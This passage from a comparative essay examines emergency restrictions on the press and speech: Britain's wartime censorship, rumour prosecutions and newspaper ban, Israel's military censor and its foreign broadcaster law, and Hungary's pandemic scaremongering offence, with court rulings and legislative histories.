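|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press censorship (outbreak of war, September 1939) | Editors, with the Ministry's censors | Facts useful to the enemy | An editor could publish anyway and risk prosecution | Ended August 1945; the defence notice committee, founded in 1912, continued |
| Regulation 39BA (threat of invasion, June 1940) | The Director of Public Prosecutions and the courts | Statements likely to cause alarm or despondency | Trial, then a ministerial review of sentences | Enforcement eased from July 1940; no peacetime offence |
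| Regulation 2D (threat of invasion, mid-1940) | The Home Secretary | Newspapers that systematically opposed the war | A debate in the House of Commons | *Daily Worker* ban lifted August 1942; no peacetime power |

### How editors submitted copy

Editors received confidential defence notices, or D notices, which listed sensitive subjects. An editor who thought a story touched on one of them sent it to the Ministry, where a censor passed it, cut it or stopped it. Ignoring the censor was not itself a crime, but Defence Regulation 3 prohibited publishing information useful to the enemy, and the censor's stamp protected a newspaper from prosecution under that rule. Irving and Townend, in *Censorship and National Security*, report that the Ministry dealt with some 650,000 stories during the war and sought only four prosecutions for deliberate breaches.

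Cyril Radcliffe, who became the Ministry's director-general in 1941, set out its principles in an account reproduced in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*. He wrote that the first list of subjects had covered "most activities known to man", and that officials agreed a revised one with the press before the end of 1939. The censors then asked only whether a fact would help the enemy's military effort. They did not censor opinions, judge whether a story was true, or stop a story because it might depress readers or give German propagandists material. Radcliffe thought any of these wider tests would have left the censor to decide what was good for the public to read. He was defending his own department, but he also described "incessant pressure" from other ministers to widen the rules.

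The system nearly failed in its second week. On 11 September 1939, a broadcast from Paris wrongly announced that British troops were attacking German forces. The Ministry persuaded the War Office to let newspapers report that the troops had arrived in France, which was true. Two hours later, the War Office saw drafts that suggested active combat and, fearing inaccurate headlines, reimposed the ban on reporting the arrival. Police went to newspaper offices, put roadblocks in Fleet Street and stopped trains carrying the morning papers. The government relented just before three in the morning.

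Ministers responded by moving censorship to a separate bureau. The armed services did not trust the bureau's civilian censors either, so some stories had to pass censorship twice, and after six months the Ministry took the work back. Separating publicity from censorship worked well for Price, but it helped little in Britain while nobody could settle disputes with the military. In June 1940 the Minister of Information proposed replacing the advisory notices with binding orders from a censorship board. Journalists opposed the plan vigorously, and it was never adopted.

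Foreign correspondents had less protection, because censors read every press cable leaving the country. In early 1942, several Australian reporters sent home dispatches that portrayed the British as indifferent to the Japanese threat to Australia. The government then let censors stop messages likely to cause grave disharmony with allies. Radcliffe had expected to use this power only in outrageous cases, but the Foreign Office invoked it over trivial details and tried to ban whole subjects, including the Allies' dealings with Admiral Darlan's regime in French North Africa. "Powers, like fires, are easier to start than to control," Radcliffe wrote. The Ministry stopped using the power in April 1944, although the Foreign Office never formally agreed.

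### The rumour prosecutions of 1940

The Ministry's Home Intelligence division, under the former BBC producer Mary Adams, produced daily reports on morale from 18 May to 27 September 1940. Fox's *Careless Talk* describes how regional officers telephoned each afternoon with what they had heard at work and in pubs. The division also drew on the police, on censors who opened private mail, and on Mass-Observation, an organisation that recorded popular opinion. In late May it warned that rumour was becoming a serious problem, but judged that most of it came from "idle, frightened suspicious people". Another report from that year, in MOI Digital's collection, treated rumour as a symptom of ignorance, bewilderment or distrust. If that was right, better information was a more suitable remedy than punishment.

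On 11 June the government issued Regulation 39BA, which made it an offence to publish statements about the war that were likely to cause alarm or despondency. Hansard (1940), the official record of Parliament, shows that an MP asked the Home Secretary, John Anderson, what those words meant. Anderson answered that it was for the courts to decide, and that he did not think they would find it difficult.

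After the fall of France, officials believed that deliberate rumours had contributed to the German victory, and Churchill ordered a stronger campaign against them. The Minister of Information, Duff Cooper, gave a radio broadcast on 11 July, and advertisements invited patriotic citizens to join Britain's "Silent Column", a play on "fifth column", the term for hidden traitors. The advertisements caricatured people such as Mr. Glumpot and Miss Teacup Whisper, and advised anyone who overheard careless talk to write it down on an old envelope. Readers were supposed to report habitual rumour-mongers to the police. Time's *Great Britain to Preserve a Way of Life* reported advertisements in 108 newspapers and 72 magazines.

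The same article reported that courts had punished 17 people for defeatist talk in a single week. William Henry Garbett, a clerk in Birmingham, got a year in prison for saying over lunch that it would be "a good job when the British Empire is finished". Kathleen Mary Bursnall, a schoolteacher in Leicester, got two months and a fine for telling soldiers they were "bloody fools" to wear their uniform. An engineer got three months for telling a clergyman about an airport he had built. The engineer may have given away something of military use, but the other two had expressed opinions, which no fact-checker could have shown to be false.

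Some enforcement was openly political. Fox cites a regional report that people in Yorkshire were uneasy about the prosecution of a prominent councillor, apparently for strongly criticising the former prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. The *Manchester Guardian* reported that police had searched the home of a Labour Party member and taken books, including one on agricultural policy by a Labour peer.

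Fox describes public reaction as overwhelmingly negative, and Home Intelligence recorded remarks such as "I'm afraid to open my mouth". Yet the Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 26 July suggests that the advertisements had reached few people. Fewer than 10% of workers at one large aircraft factory and fewer than 5% of people in a sample village had heard of the Silent Column. The prosecutions, by contrast, were a general topic of conversation. A July report from Newcastle, also in MOI Digital's collection, provides a little evidence that the crackdown worked, as it recorded that rumours had largely diminished. It also noted anxiety about the prosecutions, and a lull in the fighting that could explain the change equally well.

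On 23 July Churchill told the Commons that the Silent Column had passed into "innocuous desuetude". He had asked Anderson to review every sentence imposed for loose or defeatist talk, and to reduce or cancel those where the speaker clearly had no evil intent or systematic purpose to weaken national defence. According to Hansard, he said the government wanted to stop persistent, organised propaganda, not to "make crimes out of silly vapourings". The Spectator's *The Silent Column* welcomed the review of what it called "absurd sentences", and blamed over-officious police as well as the courts.

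The retreat was smaller than Churchill's speech suggested. Churchill refused an MP's request to withdraw or amend the regulation. Two days later, Anderson said there had been 74 cases under it, according to Hansard's *Restrictive Regulations*. By 8 August he had cancelled or reduced the penalties of 13 people, but he said, according to Hansard, that no question had arisen about whether the courts had properly convicted them. The offence remained law, unchanged. Prosecutions for disclosing military information also continued under Regulation 3, with 54 convictions in the first nine months of 1943.

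Regulation 39BA required the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions for every case, and every defendant went before a court. These safeguards did not protect people from prosecution over vague and harmless remarks, because the offence was vague and Anderson gave magistrates no special guidance on how to apply it. The government changed course because MPs and newspapers were still free to ridicule the sentences, and because its own monitoring showed that the Ministry of Information had helped to make it unpopular. It would have had less reason to do so if it had also silenced its critics.

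### The *Daily Worker* and the *Daily Mirror*

The Communist Party's newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, opposed the war from late September 1939, while the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany. In May 1940 the government adopted Regulation 2C after consulting MPs of several parties. It required ministers to warn a publication and prosecute those responsible before seizing its presses. A few weeks later, ministers added Regulation 2D without consulting those MPs. It allowed the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, to ban a newspaper without a hearing once he was satisfied that it systematically published matter "calculated to foment opposition" to winning the war. On 31 July 1940 Anderson defended the new power as necessary in case of the "direst peril", and the Commons upheld it by 98 votes to 60.

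Anderson's successor, Herbert Morrison, used it against the *Daily Worker* and a newsletter, *The Week*, on 21 January 1941, although Germany had not invaded. Morrison told MPs that no particular article had prompted him. In Hansard's *Daily Worker and The Week Suppression*, he objected to a long-standing policy of discouraging readers from helping the war effort, and said the *Daily Worker* had been warned the previous July.

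The Commons debated the ban a week later. Aneurin Bevan, a Labour MP who detested the paper's line on the war, argued that Morrison should have charged its editors in court. He pointed out that the paper had failed to weaken morale even during heavy bombing. He also warned that the power now hung over "every editorial chair in Fleet Street", so a Home Secretary could intimidate newspapers without banning another one. Morrison replied, as Hansard records, that a prosecution under Regulation 2C might take two to four months, and that even after a conviction and the loss of its press, the paper's owners could find another press the next day. He regarded the ban as a question of public policy, which the Commons should judge.

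That tribunal was not very independent. All the main parties belonged to the coalition government, which had made the vote a matter of confidence, according to the motion's seconder, Richard Acland. Six MPs voted for Bevan's wording and 323 voted against it. In February another MP suggested letting a banned newspaper appeal to the courts while the ban stayed in force, which would have met Morrison's objection about delay. The government refused, saying that an appeal would hold up a debate in the Commons, although in the *Daily Worker*'s case the Commons had already voted three weeks earlier (Hansard, 1941).

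Judges were unlikely to help without such a right of appeal. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, a detention case of November 1941, the Law Lords refused to examine whether the Home Secretary had "reasonable cause" to believe a man dangerous. Regulation 2D was even less demanding because it required only that he be "satisfied".

British communists began to support the war after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. This removed the main reason for the ban, but Morrison kept it for another fourteen months. He lifted it in August 1942, after Labour's conference had narrowly voted in May to end it. Separate orders against exporting communist papers show how an old restriction can be kept for a new reason. According to an official memorandum held by History Commons, the Ministry of Information wanted to scrap the orders because the papers now professed to support the war. The Foreign Office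 wanted to keep them because communist ideas might do harm in neutral countries.

Bevan's warning about other newspapers had proved accurate. In March 1942 the *Daily Mirror*, which supported the war, published a cartoon of a torpedoed sailor clinging to a raft, with a caption about higher petrol prices. The cartoonist, Philip Zec, said he meant to discourage waste, but ministers thought he was accusing the government of letting sailors die for oil companies' profits. Morrison threatened the paper with Regulation 2D, which he said covered more than incitements to withhold help from the war effort. The World Socialist Movement's *War-Time Restrictions On Publication* contrasted the vigorous protests from newspapers and MPs with their near silence when the government suppressed fascist papers and the *Daily Worker*. The *Mirror* was never banned, and its best protection was having powerful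 friends, which the *Daily Worker* lacked.

### Defence notices after the war

In the 1941 debate, Morrison repeated a promise that the emergency offences and powers would "vanish with the advent of victory and peace". Governments largely kept this promise on speech. Press censorship ended in August 1945, and the department that opened private mail closed at the end of September, according to Irving's *Censorship* (2024). Neither the offence of spreading alarm and despondency nor Regulation 2D became peacetime law. Other Defence Regulations, mostly economic controls, lasted until the end of 1964.

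The Ministry closed in March 1946. The Central Office of Information took over much of its publicity work and made films and posters for other departments until 2012. The Office had no minister of its own and no power to censor the press.

The defence notice committee, which officials and press representatives founded in 1912, still operates as the Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee. It has five standing notices on subjects such as military operations and intelligence methods. The committee's *How the system works* explains that the notices have no legal standing and that officials cannot issue a new one without the consent of the media members, who outnumber them seventeen to five. Editors may reject the advice. The committee most recently met in spring 2026.

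The surviving committee is better described as a restrained alternative to entrenched wartime controls. It predates both world wars and carried none of the coercive powers of 1940 into peacetime. Its rules do not accept official embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, and they exclude information that is already widely public. *Press Bureau, D Notices, and Official Control of the British Press's Record*, a study of more than 700 notices from the First World War, found that most protected dangerous information, though several went beyond any plausible threat to security. A voluntary system can also lapse without leaving an unused criminal offence on the books. Australia copied the British model, and its committee last met in 1982, according to the National Archives of Australia.

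The committee argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a voluntary system cannot by definition be censorship. This is too simple, because an editor who rejects its advice may still face an injunction or prosecution under the Official Secrets Act, and an editor who follows it does not get the kind of immunity the wartime stamp provided. A senior defence official chairs the committee. After a review in 2015, the government refused to appoint an independent chair because this might have turned an advisory body into one that arbitrates disputes.

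The notices would also be a poor model for controlling disinformation. They depend on a limited number of editors who are willing to listen, and the committee admits that it cannot influence foreign websites. They concern true information that could do damage, and when publishers ask about a manuscript, the committee does not advise on whether it is accurate.

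## Israel's military censor and foreign broadcaster law

In September 1945, a month after Britain ended press censorship at home, its administration in Palestine issued new emergency regulations with a chapter on censorship. Israel's military censor still works under that chapter, and its powers have never had an expiry date. In April 2024, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, also passed a temporary law that lets ministers shut down foreign broadcasters. The Knesset has repeatedly extended that law, which has now had five expiry dates.

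| | Military censorship | Foreign broadcaster law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unrest under British rule in Palestine | The war that began on 7 October 2023 |
| Who decides | An army officer, under powers that now belong to the Minister of Defence | The prime minister and communications minister, with the approval of the government or its security committee |
| Content covered | Anything likely to harm defence, public safety or public order | Foreign channels whose content materially harms state security |
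| Route of appeal | A petition to the High Court | Automatic review by a district court after the order takes effect; a petition to the High Court |
| End | None | 31 December 2027, unless the Knesset extends it again |

### The 1945 regulations

The Palestine Gazette published *The Defence (Emergency) Regulations, 1945* on 27 September. They replaced a series of emergency rules going back to 1936, and covered military courts and detention without trial as well as the press. Regulation 87 let the censor ban the publication of anything that, in his opinion, was likely to harm the defence of Palestine, public safety or public order. Under Regulation 97 he could order editors, printers and authors to submit material before publication, in general or on particular subjects. Regulation 98 made it an offence to tell readers that he had cut something, or to lay out a page in a way that suggested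 he had. He could also confiscate the printing press that printed a banned item.

When Israel became independent in May 1948, an ordinance kept existing law in force, subject to changes resulting from the creation of the state. Members of the Knesset tried several times to repeal the regulations but failed, although the Knesset replaced some parts with Israeli laws. The censorship chapter is still in force 78 years after the government that wrote it ended.

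Under an agreement between the Minister of Defence and the Editors' Committee, a body of newspaper editors, the censor did not use his statutory powers against papers that belonged to the committee. As with Britain's defence notices, the system normally relied on cooperation, with compulsion held in reserve. Papers outside the agreement faced the regulations in full, and one of them took the censor to court.

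### The *Schnitzer* case

In 1988 the Tel Aviv newspaper *Ha-Ir* submitted an article about the coming change of leadership at the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. The censor rejected three versions and then approved a fourth with 32 paragraphs removed. During the lawsuit that followed, he withdrew his objections to eight paragraphs and the newspaper agreed to leave out six. The other 18 mostly criticized the outgoing Mossad chief, whom the article did not name, or revealed that he would soon be replaced.

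In *Schnitzer v. Chief Military Censor* (1989), the High Court of Justice allowed publication of criticism of the Mossad's chief and news of a change in the post. The censor had argued that the criticism would damage the Mossad's relations with foreign agencies and with its agents in the field, and that the news would endanger the chief by drawing attention to his movements. The court found that the censor had not proved either claim.

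In *Schnitzer*, Justice Aharon Barak held that the censor may stop a publication only if there is a "near certainty" that it would cause substantial and grave harm to security. The court had developed this test in a 1953 case about a newspaper, and both sides accepted it. Barak reasoned that the regulations had become part of the law of a democracy, so judges had to interpret them in line with its values, including free expression. He also held that judges need not defer to the censor just because Regulation 87 refers to "his opinion". Britain's Law Lords had deferred to the Home Secretary in that way in 1941, but Barak asked whether the censor had reasonable evidence.

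The ruling made the censor's power much narrower than the text of the regulation but left it in place. Barak accepted that security must prevail when the two values cannot coexist. The test also helps only those who sue. The censor first rejected the article on 3 August 1988, and *Ha-Ir* did not win until 10 January 1989, a long delay for a report on an upcoming appointment.

### Bans and cuts since 2011

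*+972 Magazine*, an online magazine run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, has collected the censor's yearly totals since 2011. It obtained the recent totals through requests made jointly with the Movement for Freedom of Information, an Israeli group. Its *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* (2025) gives the totals for 2024, and News Times' *Israel's censor silenced 5,700 reports in 2025* (2026) gives the later totals and the earlier average.

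| Period | Items banned | Items partly censored |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2011–2023 | about 320 | about 2,300 |
| 2024 | 1,635 | 6,265 |
| 2025 | 753 | 4,974 |

Bans fell by more than half in 2025 but were still more than double the earlier average. *15 articles a day* (Brison, 2026) reports that censorship that year peaked during the war with Iran.

The rise could reflect more wartime news rather than a stricter censor. Oren Persico, who writes for the Israeli media criticism site The Seventh Eye, told the Columbia Journalism Review that with more wars "there are just more things to censor" (*Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up*, 2026). In 2024 journalists submitted roughly 20,000 items and the censor intervened in 38% of them, also a record by the magazine's count. But that percentage is hard to interpret too, because journalists may submit more sensitive stories in wartime. It also doesn't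 show how much the censor cut, since a partly censored item may have lost one place name or most of its substance.

Readers cannot check the censor's decisions, because he does not give reasons and outlets may not mark what he has cut. The military may not censor an article merely because it would damage the state's reputation, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Under the radar, Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025), but Haggai Mattar of *+972 Magazine* told the group that the censor does this. Rare leaks have shown that censored stories included military operational details and the Netanyahu family's financial transactions. It is difficult to see how a prime minister's family finances could meet the near-certainty test, though a few leaks cannot show how common such cases are.

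The totals also exclude stories that journalists decide not to write. Gideon Levy, a columnist for the newspaper *Haaretz*, thinks self-censorship has done more than the censor to promote the government's line. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that Israeli media showed almost nothing of the suffering in Gaza, and that "nobody asked the media not to show it". Persico added that many Israelis would prefer stricter censorship because they worry about news that might help the enemy.

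### Strike footage in the wars with Iran

Israel fought Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. On 3 March 2026, CNN's Erin Burnett was on air from Tel Aviv when she saw interceptors rising. She told viewers that CNN would not show them live because the Israeli government did not want to reveal where they came from.

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the censor barred Israeli and foreign media from showing interceptor launch sites and from publishing where Iranian missiles had hit military targets. The chief censor, Brigadier General Netanel Kula, also told journalists to submit their reporting on a long list of subjects before publication, including operations, intelligence, impact sites, munitions stocks and weaknesses in the country's defences. Foreign outlets had usually dealt with the censor only over footage filmed while embedded with the army, but CNN's Jerusalem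 bureau chief wrote that the rules had tightened in this war.

Most items on that list would have fitted Byron Price's press code. A missile crew that learns where its last shot landed can correct its aim. But the location of a hit also helps Israelis judge how well their defences are working. Mairav Zonszein, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, said the censor helps the military build a narrative that it is wearing down Iran's capabilities. Asked about its own coverage, CNN said it reports every Iranian strike and keeps full editorial control. A ban on locations therefore need not hide the strikes themselves, and it is easier to justify than the bans on strike footage in some Gulf states.

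The justification weakens after the fighting stops. In August 2025, two months after the first war with Iran, the Israeli news site Walla reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office at the military headquarters in Tel Aviv was unusable and needed renovation, but did not explain what had happened to it. The Columbia Journalism Review suspects the censor was the reason, but nobody outside the process can confirm this. American papers could print what they had held back once Price's codes ended with the war, whereas Israel's censorship has no set end date.

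Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister, has threatened to use the censorship rules against reporters. He promised "a determined and tough police force" for anyone who endangers citizens "in the name of 'journalistic reporting'". His ministry controls the national police, who have had a role in closing foreign broadcasters since December 2025.

### How the Al Jazeera law began

The military censor's power to stop reporters in Israel from publishing a story does not extend to editing broadcasts from Qatar. On 1 April 2024 the Knesset voted 71 to 10 for a law that allows such broadcasts to be blocked in Israel, according to International IDEA's *Knesset passes law facilitating closure of foreign networks* (2024). The law's main target was Al Jazeera, a Qatari broadcaster that Israeli authorities accuse of spreading propaganda for Hamas.

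The Knesset's 2024 bill on preventing harm to state security by a foreign broadcaster allowed the communications minister to stop a foreign channel's broadcasts, close its offices, seize its equipment and block its website. The prime minister first had to be convinced that the channel's content materially harmed state security. Ministers also had to ask the army, the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) and the Mossad for professional opinions, and could act once they had at least one. The communications minister then needed the prime minister's consent and approval from the government or its security committee.

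Each order lasted up to 45 days, and ministers could renew it. They had to bring it to the president of a district court, or a deputy, within 24 hours after it took effect. The judge had to consider within three days whether to change or shorten it, but the order stayed in force in the meantime.

The law itself was to expire on 31 July 2024, or earlier if the wartime emergency on the home front or the major military operations ended first. Before the final vote, the opposition Labor party proposed requiring a judge to approve each order in advance, allowing ministers to renew an order no more than twice, and requiring them to report to the Knesset every three months. Two members of the governing Likud party, Ariel Kallner and Moshe Saada, wanted to delete the expiry clause. The law passed with the expiry clause and without a limit on renewals.

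Israel shut down Al Jazeera's operations on 5 May. In June, Judge Shai Yaniv of the Tel Aviv District Court upheld the ban, and his ruling referred to an ongoing relationship between the channel and "the terrorist organization", according to J-Wire's *Israeli High Court orders government to explain ban on Al Jazeera*. Maktoob Media's *Israel extends ban on Al Jazeera for 45 days* reports that the court called the measure "precedent-setting" and allowed another 45 days after the initial 35. It adds that Yaniv said he had seen enough evidence but did not specify any. Automatic review gave the channel a hearing, which Herbert Morrison never gave the *Daily Worker*. However, a closed broadcaster can do little to challenge a ruling that does not disclose the evidence against it.

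### Four extensions

On 18 July 2024, two weeks before the law was due to lapse, the Knesset voted 26 to 8 (Rappaport, 2024) to extend it until 30 November. A second extension took it to the end of May 2025. That month members voted 16 to 2 to extend it for another six months (JNS, *Knesset extends 'Al Jazeera' ban six more months*, 2025). The explanatory notes to that extension cited the security agencies' position, the continuing military operations and the situation on the home front.

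That reasoning no longer held by the end of 2025. A ceasefire halted the war in Gaza in October, and on 1 December the Knesset voted to end the wartime state of emergency. Under its 2024 wording, the broadcaster law would have ended with the emergency. But overnight on 22–23 December, members voted 22 to 10 for a new version that did not depend on one, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities' power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security* (2025). International IDEA lists the law as in continuous effect since 2024, although the May extension was due to expire three weeks before this vote.

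The expiry dates forced the government to return to the Knesset and defend the law, but did not ensure high turnout. Of the Knesset's 120 members, 81 voted on the original law and only 18 on the extension of May 2025. A rule requiring a larger majority at each renewal, which some scholars propose, would probably have ended the law in July 2024.

### What changed in December 2025

News reports disagreed about whether the law had become permanent. Kallner had proposed a bill to make it permanent, and the Knesset's national security committee was preparing it by January 2025 under a title that included the words "permanent provision". JNS's *Knesset advances bill to permanently ban 'Al Jazeera'* also describes the version that passed its first reading that autumn as permanent. IMEMC, a Palestinian news site, reported that this version passed by 50 votes to 41 and would have let the minister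 act without judicial approval or periodic review.

The final text, the Knesset's statute of 23 December 2025, instead has "temporary provision" in its title, expires on 31 December 2027 and keeps the district court's review. As under the 2024 procedure, ministers do not need a judge's approval before an order takes effect. The Times of Israel nonetheless wrote that a ban required no judicial review, and Arab News' *Israel extends foreign media ban law until end of 2027* (2025) presented the lack of court approval as a change from the earlier law.

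| | April 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an emergency | The law would end with the home-front emergency or the major military operations | None |
| Maximum length of an order | 45 days, renewable | 90 days, renewable |
| Court review | Within three days, while the order stays in force | The same |
| Bodies that can supply the required opinion | Army, Shin Bet, Mossad | The same, and the police |
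| Area where the channel broadcasts | Israel | Israel and the West Bank |
| Online content | The channel's website | The website and live streams on platforms |
| Satellite reception | No specific power | The defence minister can have it blocked |

Because the orders last longer, ministers have to justify a ban to a judge half as often. Adding the police may matter more in practice. Ministers must still ask every security body for its view, but one opinion is enough, and it can now come from the police, which Ben-Gvir controls.

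### Security and the critics' reply

Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi defended the new version by saying that terrorist channels were out of bounds "in normal times as well as under a state of emergency". If a station works for an armed group, a ceasefire does not make it harmless, and a law that lapsed with every ceasefire would let it return between wars. But this is an argument for a permanent power, and it is hard to reconcile with the notes to the May extension, which justified the law by the fighting.

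The Association for Civil Rights in Israel and Al Jazeera have petitioned the High Court against the law, arguing that it violates freedom of expression, freedom of the press and the public's right to information. Opponents warned during the legislative process that it could have a "chilling effect" on other outlets, Ben-Nun writes in *National security or freedom of speech?*. Ahmad Tibi, an Arab member of the Knesset, proposed repealing the law in 2025, arguing that Israelis especially needed Al Jazeera when public debate had narrowed dramatically.

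The critics have a strong point about proportionality. The law lets ministers close a whole channel, including its accurate reports and its coverage of subjects unrelated to the war, without showing that anything it broadcast was false. The military censor doesn't have to show falsity either, and Regulation 88 lets him ban a whole newspaper, but the thousands of interventions he reports each year concern individual items. A ban on a channel could still pass the three-part test if the channel's harmful broadcasts were frequent and nothing milder would stop them, but the public can hardly judge whether that is so while the evidence stays secret.

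It is also unclear whether the ban works. At a High Court hearing in July 2025, Supreme Court President Yitzhak Amit first said it was a weighty issue that Israelis could not see "what the whole world sees". He then pointed out that they could, because Al Jazeera was available on YouTube and many homes in Arab communities had satellite dishes, according to The Seventh Eye. A ban this easy to avoid does less damage to the right to information, but it also does less for security, so it is harder to call necessary. The December law addressed this by adding the powers over live streams and satellite reception. If these powers work, they will strengthen both the security argument and the objection that Israelis are losing access to information.

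On 26 January 2026 the government extended the bans on Al Jazeera and the Beirut-based channel Al Mayadeen by another 90 days. The extension came three months into the ceasefire in Gaza and a month before the next war with Iran. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2026) called on Israel to lift all restrictions on foreign broadcasters.

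## Emergency rules on false news in Hungary, Ukraine and South Korea

The Knesset repeatedly renewed a temporary law. Parliaments in Hungary, Ukraine and South Korea each handled emergency controls on speech differently. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament gave the government open-ended powers and created a new crime of spreading falsehoods during an emergency. Ukraine's parliament renewed martial law at short intervals after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law, which included a ban on fake news, less than three hours after the president announced it in December 2024.

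| | Hungary | Ukraine | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The COVID-19 pandemic, later the war in Ukraine | Russia's invasion | A political deadlock that the president blamed on "anti-state forces" |
| Who decided | The government, by decree; police and courts for the offence | The president, with parliament's approval; the military command | The president and an army general |
| Content covered | False or distorted facts that could obstruct emergency measures | Military information, justification of Russia's aggression, television news | "Fake news" and all media |
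| Route of appeal | The courts and the Constitutional Court | The courts | None that anyone had time to use |
| End | June 2020, then May 2026 after a second period | Martial law lapses unless parliament renews it | About six hours after the announcement |
| What remained | The offence, for use in future emergencies, and many former decrees | Some wartime offences have no end date | No restriction from the decree |

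### Hungary's open-ended mandate

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" on 11 March 2020. This is one of the constitution's "special legal orders", during which the government may issue decrees that override ordinary statutes. Normally such a decree lapses after 15 days unless parliament agrees to extend it. On 30 March parliament, where Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally held two-thirds of the seats, agreed in advance to extend these decrees.

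The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) let the government suspend statutes, depart from their provisions and take "other extraordinary measures" by decree. It required these measures to be necessary and proportionate to fighting the epidemic. The decrees could stay in force until the government ended the state of danger, though Parliament could withdraw its authorisation earlier. The act also stopped all by-elections and referendums during the state of danger.

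According to the act's preamble, the epidemic might prevent parliament from meeting. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2020), a human rights group, pointed out that parliament stayed busy throughout the spring and passed several laws unrelated to the virus. Parliament could therefore also have met every month to renew the government's powers.

### The offence of scaremongering

Section 10 of the act changed the Criminal Code. Hungary already had an offence of scaremongering, but it applied only at the scene of a public danger, such as a flood or a gas explosion. It covered false or distorted statements likely to cause disturbance or unrest among a large group of people there, and the maximum sentence was three years. *A rémhírterjesztés tényállása a pandémia tükrében* (Ripszám, 2023) cites official statistics that recorded only four cases in the ten years before the pandemic. The best-known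 case began in 1998, when an employee at a provincial branch of Postabank warned widely that the bank was about to collapse. Prosecutors charged the employee, but the bank did get into trouble, and the court acquitted the employee.

The government argued that the old offence did not suit an epidemic because the danger was not confined to one place, so the new subsection dropped the location requirement. It punished anyone who, during a special legal order and before a large audience, stated or spread a false claim or a distorted fact in a way likely to obstruct or frustrate "the effectiveness of the defence". The penalty was one to five years in prison.

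Removing the location made sense, since a false claim posted in one town can change what people do in another. Ripszám describes an investigation of a man in Nagykanizsa who posted that everyone vaccinated in a village near Nyíregyháza had died. Such a claim could endanger lives by keeping people from getting vaccinated. The phrase about the defence caused trouble because experts in spring 2020 still disagreed about which measures worked, so the police had to judge whether a statement obstructed a policy whose effects nobody knew.

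A man who regularly commented on public affairs took this objection to the Constitutional Court in April 2020. He gave the example of masks, which the World Health Organization did not then want to make compulsory, although other authorities did. He argued that someone who firmly took one side could be prosecuted if that side later turned out to be wrong. He also imagined a mayor who learned of an outbreak and hesitated to warn residents.

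### Investigations and convictions

The early cases gave him some support. The Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 15/2020 (VII. 8.) AB* (2020) reports that, according to the Prosecutor General, prosecutors had intervened against unlawful steps by investigators in three of the first ten cases. Investigators had mistaken criticism and political opinions on Facebook for scaremongering, and in one case had misclassified what was at most an insult. On 25 May the Prosecutor General's office issued guidelines stating that a claim was punishable only if it went beyond criticism of particular measures and could lead people to act against the rules on the epidemic.

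| Date | Cases under the new offence |
|---|---|
| Late May 2020 | 10 cases, 1 indictment |
| End of July 2020 | 134 investigations, 6 people or cases charged, 1 conviction |
| End of 2022 | 3 final judgments in total |

The July figures come from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and the total for 2022 from Dorang (2023), in *A koronavírustagadók kriminalizálása, elemzés a rémhírterjesztésről a vírus után*. They suggest that prosecutors and courts filtered out most of the cases police sent them. But an investigation can frighten people even if the case is later dropped. In at least two cases, police took people to the station over Facebook posts critical of the government. On their YouTube channel, police also posted a video of one suspect being led from his home to a police car, and it drew more than 75,000 views before they removed it. Prosecutors eventually had both cases dropped. Journalists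 reported that sources had become reluctant to talk to them, even anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

In July 2020 the Constitutional Court upheld the offence, with one dissent. According to Ripszám, the court had found twenty years earlier that a previous scaremongering offence restricted free expression unnecessarily and disproportionately, but had left room for limits in wartime and other emergencies. The new offence applied only in such periods. The judges thought its terms were clear enough to interpret, since similar wording appears elsewhere in the Criminal Code.

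They did attach a binding condition that courts may punish only a statement that the speaker "ought to have known" was false, or had personally distorted, and that could obstruct emergency measures. The reasoning is stricter and repeatedly requires actual knowledge that the statement was false. It also excludes claims still in dispute when they are made, and allows criticism of official measures. "Ought to have known" could cover someone who carelessly shares a false post, but the reasoning would rule this out because it treats scaremongering as an intentional crime.

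On either reading, the ruling protects speakers much better than the wording of the offence alone. It did less to restrain the police, because an officer can open an investigation before anyone has established what the suspect knew. The court noted that people could file further complaints about how judges applied the offence in particular cases. But that remedy comes after a prosecution, and most of the people under investigation were never prosecuted.

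### What outlived the enabling act

The government ended the state of danger on 18 June 2020, and parliament repealed the enabling act. A transitional act took effect the same day. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee found that this act copied the power to suspend statutes almost word for word into the permanent law on disaster management. The government could use that power again in the next epidemic without a new enabling act.

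The scaremongering offence also survived the end of the enabling act in June 2020, because Section 10 had amended the Criminal Code permanently. It can apply only during a special legal order, but the government declared another state of danger less than five months later, in November 2020, and a further one in February 2021. From 2022 the government cited the war in neighbouring Ukraine instead of the virus. The Constitutional Court had already said that the offence covered every kind of special legal order, so a crime that parliament created for an epidemic could also be applied during an emergency declared over a war.

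Hungary's parliament repeatedly extended the state of danger, and Orbán's government governed under it for an entire four-year term, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). Shortly before the 2026 election, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) complained that the government was still issuing decrees unrelated to the war it used to justify the state of danger.

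Péter Magyar's Tisza party won that election. Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May, because at least 160 emergency decrees were still in force and would otherwise lapse all at once. It declined. At its first sitting, on 9 May, the new parliament turned emergency decrees, including caps on fuel prices and shop margins, into ordinary law. *Hungary* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, dates the end of the state of danger to 13 May and the start of the new act to the next day. Magyar announced that the country was "saying goodbye to rule by decree", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hungary’s Magyar scraps state of emergency introduced by Orbán* (2026).

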